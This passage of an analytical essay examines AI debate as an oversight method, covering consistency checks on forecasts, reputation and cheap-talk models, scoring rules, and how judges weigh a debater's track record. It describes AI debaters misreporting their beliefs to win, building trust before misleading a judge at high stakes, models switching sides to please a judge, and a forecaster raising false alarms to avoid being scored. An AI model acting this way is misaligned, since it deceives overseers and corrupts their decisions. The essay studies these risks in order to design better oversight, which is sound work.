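At least one of B's four answers must be wrong. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested AI models with ten rules of this kind in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They measured each violation by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. If a model gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning an election, a trader can sell it a 60-cent bet on each party that pays $1 if that party wins. The trader collects $1.20, pays out no more than $1, and keeps at least 20 cents whoever wins.

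OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, often broke even the simplest rule, that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%. On questions from forecasting platforms, its two probabilities were at least as inconsistent as 50% and 60% in 58% of cases.

More consistent models also tended to be more accurate, which suggests that a judge could use the checks before any outcome is known. The most informative rule was that the chance of one event, times the chance of a second if the first happens, must equal the chance of both. Across the models, violations of this rule correlated at 0.92 with the Brier score on questions from forecasting platforms, and at 0.71 on questions from news articles. The rule about opposites was much less informative, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that they tested few forecasters,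 and that better models may simply be both more consistent and more accurate.

A forecaster can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. For example, one that always says 50% passes several consistency checks. Paleka and colleagues built a system that adjusted a model's forecasts until a trader could no longer profit from inconsistencies between them. This made the forecasts more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but didn't reliably improve their consistency on other rules or their accuracy.

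Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, explain why such repairs can fail. Suppose a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one percentage point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. The second figure can't be higher than the first, since anyone who wins by five points has also won by one. Changing both to 45% removes the contradiction. But if the true chances are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was exactly right, and the repair leaves a judge who needed only that forecast with a less accurate one, even though the pair is closer to the truth overall.

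Yuan and colleagues did better by training a second model to read the reasoning behind related forecasts before changing them. On 1,587 questions, this model improved the Brier score of a forecaster built on GPT-5.1 by 9.3% and reduced the forecaster's inconsistencies by 82% to 90%. Without access to the reasoning, it improved the Brier score by only 2.7%. An untrained model made the forecasts perfectly consistent but about 4% less accurate.

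Robert de Neufville wrote on Telling the Future in August 2026 that AI forecasters now understand that probabilities add up to 100%. The forecaster that Yuan and colleagues started with may have understood this too, but it answered each question separately, and its probabilities for an event and its opposite typically added up to about 20 percentage points above or below 100%. A judge should therefore ask related questions separately, since a model given them together can easily make the numbers agree.

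In a dispute over a prior, both debaters may pass. Suppose A and B agree that the trial run finds a fault in five out of six systems that are going to fail and in one out of six that are not. Each could then give these answers:

| Chance of | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure in the first year | 2% | 20% |
| A fault in the trial run | 18% | 30% |
| Failure after a fault | 9% | 56% |
| Failure without a fault | 0.4% | 5% |

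Each column is consistent, apart from rounding, and the original disagreement is unchanged. But the second row is useful because trial runs are quicker and more common than first years of operation. Faults in about 30% of trial runs on comparable systems would support B's prior, and faults in about 18% would support A's. The debaters may still disagree about which systems are comparable.

### How much accuracy was lost

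The loss of forecasting skill over time is the only loss that has been measured before and after, and the measurement comes from human forecasters. On questions about borders, specialists retained at 25 years about a third of the advantage over the base rate that they had at five years. On questions about nuclear weapons their advantage grew, so a judge cannot apply one standard discount to every long-range forecast.

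On AI progress, superforecasters in the tournament gave the four results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. These figures show a serious error, but they don't show how much worse either group did on AI than on familiar subjects. The Institute found that AI systems from about late 2025 did significantly worse on conditional questions, but did not report by how much. Alexander knew of no measurement for causal questions about the real world.

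Little is known about whether forecasting skill carries over to questions that are unfamiliar in more than one way. Other questions from the tournament resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

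## Whether a debater will report what it believes

B built its record on questions where stating the probability it believed gave it the best expected score. In a debate, training rewards B for persuading the judge, so the 20% it states may not be its own estimate, even if its forecasting skill extends to new kinds of software.

### One model on both sides

The problem is clearest when A and B are copies of one model, since their shared forecasting record gives no reason to trust one over the other. The record can support only a probability that the model gave before anyone assigned it a side.

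Suppose the developer asked the model about the software before the debate, and it gave an estimate of 12%. The judge can apply the model's forecasting record to that estimate. The fault in the trial run raises the estimate to 41%, so on this evidence A should win, even though the initial estimate was closer to B's figure than to A's.

Once B has a side, the judge learns nothing from its stated probability alone. Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it and it affects the outcome only by changing what the listener believes. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024), a set of lecture slides, describes cases in which such messages carry no information in any equilibrium, including when the sender always wants the listener to make the same decision. B wants the judge to answer yes whether it believes 2% or 20%, so it would claim 20% either way. The judge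 can still learn from B's arguments, because A can attack them.

### When an adviser spends its reputation

Cheap talk can become informative if the adviser will need the listener's trust again later. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a listener who must decide whether to trust an adviser with uncertain motives. The adviser becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information, and can sometimes gain by using that credibility to deceive the listener. An adviser whose interests oppose the listener's may therefore tell the truth while little is at stake, then mislead the listener once when the stakes are high.

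A simplified version shows when this happens. Suppose the judge believes the adviser until the first time it misleads, and never again. Let G be what the adviser gains by misleading the judge now, and V the value, at the next decision, of still being believed. The discount factor δ is what one unit of reward at the next decision is worth today. An adviser that misleads now gets G and nothing afterwards, while one that tells the truth keeps an opportunity worth δV. Misleading pays when:

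G > δV

Suppose an adviser with a discount factor δ of 0.9 faces ten minor decisions, each worth one unit to it, and then a launch worth 50. At the first decision, waiting for the launch is worth 0.9¹⁰ × 50, or about 17 units, so the adviser tells the truth, as it does at the other nine. By the launch, the judge has seen ten honest answers out of ten. If only minor decisions follow, the adviser gains 50 units by misleading the judge at the launch and gives up less than one.

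A judge who expects this should be suspicious of the ten answers. Salonen and Wiberg (1987), in *Reputation Pays*, describe a board that fills a post, such as the chair of a trade union club, five times in a row. A safe candidate is worth 0.5 to the board each time. The other candidate is worth 1 if he follows the board's preferred policy and nothing if he follows the opposite one. The board thinks there is a one-in-three chance that he shares its preference, so for a single term it would choose the safe candidate.

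The board appoints the riskier candidate for at least the first four of five terms. If he secretly prefers the other policy, he follows the board's for three terms, follows it with a 50% chance in the fourth, and abandons it in the fifth if he has not done so already. Following the board's policy means giving something up each term, but it keeps him in the post. The board's estimate of the chance that he shares its preference stays at one in three during the first three terms, because either type would have behaved the same way. It rises to one in two only if he follows the board's policy in the fourth term, when the other type might not have.

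B's record has the same weakness as evidence of honesty. A model that would mislead the judge about an important launch has no reason to misreport a hundred ordinary forecasts when it is scored on them. The record may still show skill. Suppose the judge is 80% sure that B is skilled enough to deserve deference, but thinks there is only a 50% chance that B is reporting its real estimate, and treats the two as independent. Full deference is then appropriate with a probability of 40%, and the blended prior is:

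0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 2% = 9.2%

After the fault, the probability of failure is 34%, compared with 49.5% for a judge who takes B's honesty for granted.

According to Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), the work that followed Sobel's found that advisers typically build trust early and then destroy it by exploiting it. But the trust may survive when the adviser reports probabilities. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extended Sobel's model to advisers with imperfect information. Because an honest adviser will sometimes be wrong too, an opportunist can mislead people repeatedly without ever being fully found out. Suppose B believes the software has a 2% chance of failing within a year but says 20%. The software will probably not fail, which is the likely outcome under either figure, so it would take many such cases to show that 2% was the better one. Misleading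 the judge is worthwhile roughly when G > cδV, where c is the chance that the judge catches the adviser this time, and here c is close to zero.

Raising the future stakes could help. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, studied a related problem in which the person receiving the advice, rather than the adviser, might be biased. When the possible conflict of interest was large and the recipient's reputation was poor, the best arrangement started with small decisions and moved on to larger ones. A biased recipient behaved well early to keep getting information later. A judge might likewise keep a debater honest by saving a more important decision for later, but this would not work for the most important decision, since no larger one would follow.

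In all these models, the adviser cares about later decisions. If training rewards a debater only for winning the current debate, V is zero, and the debater has reason to mislead the judge whenever it gains anything by doing so. Human experts who mislead a client risk future income, but B may lose nothing if its record gets worse.

### Forecasters who want to look good

Making a debater care about its reputation would create other distortions. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) compares forecasters who want to be accurate with those who want to seem well informed or to win a contest. Each forecaster has private evidence and knows what everyone expected beforehand. An honest forecast is a weighted average of the two, with more weight on whichever is more precise.

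Suppose everyone expects the economy to grow by 2%, and one forecaster has equally precise private evidence pointing to 6%. Ottaviani and Sørensen's formulas give these forecasts:

| Forecaster's aim | Weight on private evidence | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| To be as accurate as possible | 0.50 | 4.0% |
| To seem well informed to an audience that expects honesty | 0.25 | 3.0% |
| To win a contest against very many rivals | 0.62 | 4.5% |

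An audience that expects honesty would infer from a forecast of 4% that the forecaster's evidence pointed to 6%. But the forecaster expects growth of only 4%, so evidence pointing to 6% will probably look wrong. It therefore forecasts 3%, so that its evidence seems to have pointed to 4%. An audience that knows this can't just correct for it, because the forecaster would then have a reason to shade its forecast again. In equilibrium, the forecasts become vague. For example, they may reveal only whether the forecaster's evidence was above or below the general expectation.

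In the contest, the honest forecast is the one most likely to be exactly right. But rivals cluster near 2%, so a forecaster whose correct forecast is further from 2% shares the prize with fewer people. Each forecaster therefore has a reason to exaggerate how far their view is from 2%. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite studies of real forecasts whose errors fit the contest theory better. They also expect forecasters who know they are talented to exaggerate, since good evidence moves a forecaster further from the general view.

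Forecasters report honestly again if the audience commits in advance to judging them by the size of their errors. People find this commitment hard to keep because, once they know the result, they want to use everything else they know about the forecaster. An AI developer can build the rule into training, but the rule has to reward accuracy itself. Keeping whichever model comes first on a leaderboard creates a contest, in which honest reporting may not be the best way to win.

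Forecasters in this model don't care what anyone does with their forecasts, but B cares about the judge's decision because its reward depends on it. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) examines how the mere possibility of such a bias affects an honest adviser. Suppose a danger has a 50% chance of being real, and an adviser's information about it is right 90% of the time. A listener who fully trusts the adviser will put the danger at 90% after a warning. If there is a 50% chance that the adviser would issue a warning whatever its information, the same warning raises the listener's estimate to only 63%.

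Each warning also makes the adviser look more biased, even if it proves correct, because biased advisers give more warnings. An honest adviser who wants to be trusted next time therefore has a reason to withhold a true warning now. If the adviser cares enough about future trust, the advice becomes worthless. Concern for reputation also restrains biased advisers, and Morris found that its overall effect could be good or bad. A developer who penalized debaters for seeming alarmist could end up with models that understate real risks.

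### Scoring probabilities inside a debate

A developer could instead replace the reward for winning with a score for accuracy. Barnes and Christiano saw the need for this when they let debaters answer with probabilities. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and an honest debater says 98% while a dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge prefers whichever debater gave the actual outcome a higher probability, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time, so training for wins would teach debaters to overstate their confidence.

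Barnes and Christiano's remedy was a proper scoring rule, with training to maximize the expected score instead of the chance of winning. Under the logarithmic rule, a debater's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, and scores closer to zero are better. The expected scores are:

honest: 0.98 × ln 0.98 + 0.02 × ln 0.02 = −0.098

dishonest: 0.98 × ln 0.9999 + 0.02 × ln 0.0001 = −0.184

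The dishonest debater gains 0.02 each time the claim is true and loses 5.3 each time it is false, so the rare losses outweigh the frequent gains. The choice of scoring rule matters for training because under the Brier score the dishonest debater does worse by only 0.0004 on average, a difference that would be hard to learn from a limited number of questions.

Suppose a dishonest debater's argument requires two linked claims to be true, and the honest debater knows that one is false but not which. If the honest debater gives each claim 50%, it seems to allow a 25% chance that both are true, even though it knows they can't both be. Barnes and Christiano therefore have debaters state each probability assuming that the earlier answers were correct. The honest debater can then give the first claim 50%, and the second 0% if the first is true.

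A debater's forecast can't be scored until someone knows whether the claim was true. For the software, that takes a year, so during training a judge's verdict may have to stand in for the outcome. Suppose a debater believes a claim is 98% likely to be true but expects the judge to accept it only 60% of the time. If it is scored against the verdict, its expected score is −1.58 for stating 98% and −0.67 for stating 60%. The scoring rule is still proper, but it now rewards the debater for reporting how likely the judge is to accept the claim. Prover-estimator debate has the same problem when a claim reaches the human without any parts to check.

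When forecasts are scored against real outcomes, the rule rewards honest reports, so debaters have no reason to take opposing sides. Two copies of a model that are given the same information and scored only on accuracy should state the same probability. To keep them arguing, a developer has to reward them for something else as well, which gives them a reason to misreport. If B believes the probability is 2% but needs to claim 17% to win, the claim lowers its expected logarithmic score by 0.12. B will make the claim whenever the reward for winning is greater than that loss.

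### Arguing against its own belief

A judge might hope to notice when a debater doesn't believe its own case. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested whether a debater's belief affects how persuasive it is. They asked four AI models 300 questions without agreed answers, mostly moral dilemmas. Each model answered every question five times, and its most common answer counted as its belief. They dropped any question on which rewording changed a model's position, which left 145.

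The researchers then described a judge whose outlook conflicted with the model's belief and asked the model which side it would like to defend. All four models often switched to the side the judge seemed to favor. They seldom switched when given no description of the judge. When a model is given a description of the judge, its choice of side is therefore poor evidence of what it believes.

The judge in the debates was another AI model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, instructed to be objective instead of playing the character described. Each debater spoke three times, and when the debaters spoke simultaneously, each model argued both sides of every question. All four models were more persuasive when they defended their own beliefs. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

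Another possible explanation is the judge's own moral views. The judge chose the same side in about 85% of the simultaneous debates on a given question, regardless of who was arguing for it. If the judge and the debaters had similar views, a debater defending its own belief was usually defending the judge's too, and would have won more often without arguing better.

A second test supports the same conclusion. GPT-5-chat compared pairs of arguments in which one model argued both for and against its own belief on a question. It tended to prefer the arguments against the belief, rating them clearer and more relevant, with more evidence and examples. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying may take more effort and produce more elaborate arguments, as it can in people, but they don't know whether this applies to AI. Either way, a judge can't assume that the debater believes the better-argued case.

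The experiment measured moral positions, not probabilities, and the questions had no correct answers. Carro and colleagues also call their method of measuring beliefs relatively weak. The experiment doesn't show how far a debater would move a forecast to suit its side, but it gives a developer good reason to ask for the forecast before telling the model its side or its judge.

### Separating the forecast from the argument

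A developer could ask the model for the probability that the software will fail, then toss a coin to assign the sides. A high figure would help the model if it had to argue for failure and hurt it equally if it had to argue the opposite. This removes the incentive to shade the figure in one direction, but it gives the model no reason to be accurate. Training on resolved questions has to supply that reason. A model may also behave differently on questions whose answers nobody can check.

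If A and B are different models, early forecasts might show that they hardly disagree. Suppose A's model had given 10% and B's 14%. The fault raises these to 36% and 45%, which are both below 50%, so both models would have answered no. The dispute between 2% and 20% would have arisen only because one of them had to argue for yes. The judge could use each model's record to assess that model's early forecast.

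Under Barnes and Christiano's rules, the developer saves a copy of a debater whenever it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant. The copy isn't told which part of the debate the question comes from. A developer could also save a copy before assigning sides, so that A could ask it which reference classes it had used. The questions would need neutral wording, since the copy might guess which answer would help A.

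A separate forecaster, rewarded in training only for accuracy and never arguing a side, would go further. The judge would no longer have to wonder whether B chose 20% in order to win. The debaters could still dispute whether the forecaster's record covers new software and whether the forecaster overlooked any evidence. B may also know something the forecaster doesn't, and the judge can use that knowledge only if B can put it into an argument.

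Even a forecaster with no side can have a reason to misreport if its forecast affects whether the question resolves. Suppose it believes the software has a 2% chance of failing. If it reports 2%, the company launches the software and the forecaster's expected logarithmic score is −0.098. If it reports 90%, the judge stops the launch, so the question never resolves and the forecaster gets no score. That counts as zero, the best score the rule allows, so the forecaster does better by raising a false alarm.

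The developer would fix this by choosing some questions at random, resolving them regardless of what the judge decides, and scoring only those. The choice must not depend on the forecast, and the forecaster must not know which questions were chosen when it answers. Random resolution can also deter misreporting by a debater that still earns a reward for winning, but the penalty has to be larger when fewer questions resolve. If one question in 20 resolves, B's expected penalty for claiming 17% instead of 2% falls from 0.12 to 0.006, and the developer would have to multiply the score by 20 to restore it.

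For safety-critical software, random resolution would sometimes mean launching a system that the judge considers dangerous. The trial run is a safer test because it can take place whatever the judge later decides about the launch. If B believes A's figures of 2% for a failure and 18% for a fault, but claims 20% and 30%, its false forecast of a fault lowers its expected logarithmic score by 0.038. B is scored on that forecast as soon as the trial run ends. The developer would have to record both forecasts before the run begins, and a single trial would still be weak evidence of whether B had been honest.

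## How judges weigh track records and what they should ask to see

Even if B reports its forecasts honestly, the judge has to weigh them correctly. Nobody appears to have run an experiment in which a debater cites its forecasting record to a judge. The closest evidence comes from experiments on how people and AI models respond to advice when they know something about the adviser.

### People and accuracy figures

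Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,994 people to predict whether participants in real speed-dating events would want to see their dates again. Each person made 40 predictions, and after each one saw a model's prediction and could switch to it. Everyone saw the same model predictions, but some people read that the model's accuracy on earlier cases was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%, while others read nothing about its accuracy.

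At first, people who had read one of the two highest stated figures followed the model more often. Halfway through, everyone learned that the model had been right in 16 of the first 20 cases. After that, the stated figure had much less influence, explaining about 1.4% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer, down from about 6%.

In a second experiment, with 757 people, some learned that the model had been right in only 11 of 20 cases. After that, whether the stated accuracy had been 60% or 90% had no detectable effect on their trust. This was sensible, because a model that is right 90% of the time would do that badly less than once in 10,000 sets of 20 cases. But in a third experiment, with 1,042 people, which compared stated accuracies of 50% and 90%, people still trusted the model more when given the higher figure, even after the same poor result.

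People may also rely too much on a short run of results. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, repeated the dating task with a confidence score attached to each of the model's predictions. The scores affected how likely people thought the model was to be right, but had no reliable effect on whether they followed it. The accuracy figures did affect whether people followed the model, especially the figure from the first 20 cases. Rechkemmer and Yin call this reliance on so few trials potentially irrational. A model that is right 80% of the time will get between 13 and 19 cases out of 20 right in about 96% of runs.

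A judge would also be wrong to treat B's record like one of these accuracy figures. In the dating task, a high figure was a reason to adopt the model's answer. B's record can support only B's 20% probability, not B's answer of yes to the judge's question.

### Confident advisers who turn out to be wrong

Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) report in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* that an error damages a confident witness's credibility more than a hesitant one's. In the first of their two experiments, described by Jarrett (2007) in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*, 48 students read one of four versions of a courtroom transcript about a theft on campus. They generally found a witness who was absolutely sure more credible than one who admitted doubt. But when the witness had made a mistake about when the thief left, they found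 the one who had admitted doubt more credible.

In the second experiment, 103 people read conflicting accounts of a car accident from a confident witness and an uncertain one. They found the confident witness more credible at first, but preferred the uncertain one after learning that both had made a mistake about what they were doing earlier that day. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney also had people choose between two opposing witnesses to an accident, and concluded that credibility depends on good calibration and that neither confidence nor accuracy is enough to explain it.

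These people were right to care about calibration, but they judged it from a single mistake, which in the second experiment was unrelated to the accident. Debater A could exploit this habit by presenting the eight events that B gave a 20% chance and that happened as mistakes, although a calibrated forecaster who makes forty such forecasts should expect about eight of the events to happen.

Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, gave people more evidence. They asked 184 people to estimate the weights of ten strangers from head-and-shoulders photographs, with help from an adviser who had supposedly seen full-length pictures. The adviser was either about 95% or about 30% confident, and either right or wrong on all of the first five photographs. People learned the true weight after each of those five photographs. At the end, they rated the adviser's credibility from 1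 to 5.

| Adviser | Right on the first five | Wrong on the first five |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 4.00 | 2.23 |
| Unconfident | 3.67 | 2.84 |

People moved their estimates 84% of the way to the advice of accurate advisers and 54% of the way to the advice of inaccurate ones. The adviser's confidence had no significant effect on how far they moved.

Confidence mattered more when feedback was missing. In a second study, with 377 people, those who never learned the true weights moved 93% of the way toward confident advisers' estimates and 60% of the way toward unconfident ones', whether or not the advice was right. Another group could buy feedback on the adviser for one lottery ticket per photograph, when a perfect estimate could earn at most two. Only 35% of people with a confident adviser ever bought feedback, compared with 53% of those with an unconfident one. People were therefore less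 likely to check the advisers who could mislead them more. A judge who has to ask for a debater's record and spend time reading it may make the same mistake.

### AI judges

AI models differ widely in how they use a source's record. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 models conflicting reports from two sources and told them how often each source's earlier reports had been correct. They then swapped the two histories and kept everything else the same. The table shows results for six of the models on 300 closely matched scenarios. The last column gives the percentage-point change in how often the model chose a report after its source gained the better history.

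| Model | Correctly named the source with the better history | Effect of the swap on its choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 |

All six models could tell which source had the better history, but some of them hardly used this when choosing. If nothing else separates two reports, it makes sense to pick the one from the better source, as GPT-6 Sol always did. But that choice doesn't show whether a model would give a record the right weight against other evidence. Giving two of the Qwen models an explicit principle for weighing evidence increased the effect of the swap by 39 and 47 points. A developer could run the same test on a judge before a debate by swapping A's and B's records and seeing whether the verdict changes.

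Two models in another experiment responded to an adviser's suggestion even when its stated accuracy made it worthless. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) compares their reactions with Bayes' rule on multiple-choice questions. With four options, and wrong predictions spread evenly over the other three, the likelihood ratio for the option that a predictor picks is:

3 × accuracy ÷ (1 − accuracy)

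At 25% accuracy the ratio is one, so the prediction should change nothing, and at 0% the predicted option must be wrong. Yet both models moved substantially toward the predicted option in both cases, and they moved further at 1% accuracy than at 5%.

A professional title can have a large effect on a model's answers without any track record behind it. *Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) tested 11 models on exam questions with an added line saying that a person with one of four levels of expertise in the field thought a particular option was correct. One version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 54.3% of a set of medical questions correctly without a suggestion. A wrong suggestion lowered its accuracy by 1.9 percentage points when it came from a first-year medical student, and by 35.6 points when it came from a board-certified physician. A correct suggestion from the physician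 raised its accuracy by 38.1 points.

Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, tested whether such changes of mind help on balance. Five models answered 1,989 yes-or-no questions in medicine, science and law, each with an excerpt meant to settle the answer. Tang and Lin then told the models, without giving reasons, that an assistant specialized in the field disagreed, and let them revise their answers. Accuracy fell in all five models, by 1.9 to 16.1 points.

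A more accurate judge has more correct answers to lose when it changes its mind. If a judge is right on 90 of 100 questions and abandons a tenth of its correct answers, it loses nine and must correct all ten of its mistakes to come out ahead. Labeling the assistant an expert explained only part of the drop in accuracy, since some models lost as much when the assistant was anonymous. In further tests, the models tended to change their answers more often when the prompt described the assistant as more reliable.

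Being able to investigate doesn't protect an AI judge from this influence. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, had four AI models judge whether AI agents had completed tasks such as moving a database. The judges could run code and inspect the results. A false note saying that a domain expert had already reached the opposite verdict overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts. In most of these errors by the two Claude judges, the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion, and then deferred to the note.

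Brown and colleagues also tried warning one judge that earlier reviews might be unreliable. The warning cut the share of correct verdicts that the note overturned from 18% to 5%, but it also cut the share of wrong verdicts that the note corrected from 30% to 12%. Suppose the judge alone is right on 80 of 100 cases, and the note always contradicts it. On average, the judge loses 14.4 correct verdicts and gains six without the warning, compared with losing four and gaining 2.4 with it. The warning helps, but the judge would do better still if it could tell good advice from bad.

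The judge's explanation may not reveal the influence either. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports that AI judges favored answers labeled as coming from experts over those labeled as coming from other people or from AI, and almost never mentioned the labels in their explanations. A developer who wants to know whether B's record affected a verdict therefore has to rerun the debate without the record.

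A judge also needs to know its own record. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the more competent a model is on a question, the more reliable a source must be to improve its answer. A source that helps on a hard question can therefore do harm on an easy one, and no rule based only on the source's reliability was best for any of the nine models in the study. People seem to understand this, since in the dating experiments they tended to trust the model more when it had done better than they had.

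### Judges who already hold a strong belief

The judge of the software dispute starts from 2% and may be reluctant to move. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) studied such reluctance in 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones. They judged factual claims about the disease, for example that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. Two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides, citing sources, and participants could question them.

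Across 448 debates, the judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. Both groups improved by about seven points. A single AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time barely changed accuracy overall but lowered it from 63% to 56% among people with mainstream views. Rahman and colleagues also tested claims about climate change, but only with AI judges.

Debate did less to help judges know how confident to be. Their stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after hearing a single adviser, where lower is better. Always reporting 50% would have scored 0.25, so even judges who had heard both sides were only slightly better than that at estimating whether they were right.

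In the later experiments by Carro and colleagues, people were right more often when they were highly confident. Judgments with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were correct 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all judgments, but only 28% of judgments were that confident. When AI judges were not told to hold a particular belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered that of the small model Gemma-3-4B from 72% to 48%.

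Adding more judges did not reliably help. Carro and colleagues had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 read a debate and then discuss it. A copy that alone held the right view gave it up 26% of the time, while one that alone held the wrong view corrected it only 18% of the time. Panels of different models did better.

Neither study tested track records. The judges saw no figures on how often the debaters had been right, and both debaters were always the same model, so any record would have belonged equally to both sides. The results show that arguments can correct some judges with strong beliefs, but it is unknown whether a forecasting record would do so.

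### A debate in which B offers its record

Research on forecasting and strategic advice suggests five things the judge should ask B for, but nobody has tested this combined list as a protocol.

1. Every forecast from every version of B that the developer tried, fixed before the events happened.
2. B's scores on questions that A also answered.
3. B's results for the class of past questions nearest to the one in dispute.
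4. The number of past cases in that class to which B gave a probability close to the one it now claims.
5. The probability that B's model gave before it had a side to argue or knew about the fault in the trial run.

Suppose the judge again starts from 2% and thinks there is a 50% chance that B's 20% deserves full deference, which gives a blended prior of 11%. For each answer B gives, the judge then multiplies the odds that B deserves deference by a likelihood ratio. The figures below are invented, and a real judge would have to estimate the first two ratios roughly.

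The judge starts with the complete list of forecasts and sets aside eight of B's 20% forecasts for a later check because they are about software launches. The rest look good, but the list shows that the developer tried five versions of B and offered the record of the best one. This lowers the ratio from four to about three, by the earlier reasoning about selection, so the judge's trust in B rises to 75%. On 60 questions that A also answered, B's score is slightly better than A's. The judge treats this as a ratio of four to three, which brings trust to 80% and the prior to 16.4%.

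B then presents the eight launches. One system failed in its first year, which is about what a 20% forecast implies. A objects that three of the eight were from-scratch replacements for older programs, and only the other five were really first-of-a-kind. None of those five failed. B answers that the three belong in the class because the disputed software also replaces an older program.

If B's 20% deserves no deference, the judge expects such systems to fail 2% of the time. The likelihood ratios for the two classes are:

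A's class: 0.8⁵ ÷ 0.98⁵ = 0.36

B's class: (8 × 0.2 × 0.8⁷) ÷ (8 × 0.02 × 0.98⁷) = 2.4

Trust in B falls to 59% with A's class and rises to 91% with B's. The chance of failure after the fault is then 42% with A's class and 53% with B's, so the verdict depends on whether the judge counts three old launches, one of which failed. The result is so unstable because the judge has only five or eight cases at the right probability (the fourth item on the list), even though B's record contains a hundred forecasts.

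Finally, the judge asks what B's model said before it had a side. The answer is 14%.

| What the judge has learned | Trust in B | Prior | After the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about B's record | 50% | 11% | 38% |
| Full list of forecasts, best of five versions | 75% | 15.5% | 48% |
| B slightly ahead on the questions A answered | 80% | 16.4% | 49.5% |
| Nearest class as A defines it: no failures in five | 59% | 12.7% | 42% |
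| Nearest class as B defines it: one failure in eight | 91% | 18.3% | 53% |
| B's model said 14% before it had a side | at most 100% | at most 14% | at most 45% |

The last answer decides the verdict for A but leaves the dispute about classes unresolved, since even a judge who trusted the model completely would now put the chance of failure at 45%. B could still win by showing that its model's forecasts of such failures tend to be too low, or by giving a reason for 20% that the model's 14% forecast didn't take into account. A could challenge either argument.

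The judge should therefore ask for the early probability first. It is easy to obtain if the developer recorded it, and the judge can use it to decide which past forecasts to examine. In this debate the judge looked at how often B's 20% forecasts came true, although the forecasts near 14% were more relevant. If the early probability had been 20%, though, the choice of class would have decided the case.

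### The expertise the judge needs

To choose between 2% and 20% directly, the judge would have to know what makes new software fail and how closely this system resembles earlier ones. Most of the checks on the list require less expertise. A clerk can check that a record of forecasts is complete and unaltered, provided the developer registered every version in advance. Comparing two scores, or working out how surprising five launches without a failure would be, takes some training in statistics. A judge who learns those methods can also use them in debates about elections or medicine, where knowledge of software failures would be of little use.

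The nearest class is the exception, because deciding whether three rewritten programs belong with the disputed one takes some of the same knowledge as choosing the prior. The judge can first calculate the result for each class, as in the table, and ignore the dispute over classes if the verdict is the same. If the verdict depends on the class, an independent software engineer could sort the old questions without seeing B's forecasts, the outcomes, or which debater each choice would help. The engineer would only have to say which past systems resemble this one, not estimate how often any of them fail.

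The developer should show the judge all five items at the start of every debate, because many people in the weight-guessing study would not pay even a small price to check an adviser. An AI judge may also need an explicit rule for using the items, because several models in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues identified which source had the better record but then did not use that information. The rule could be the blending calculation itself, which the judge's software can run once the judge has estimated how reliable B is. Both debaters could then see and challenge those estimates.
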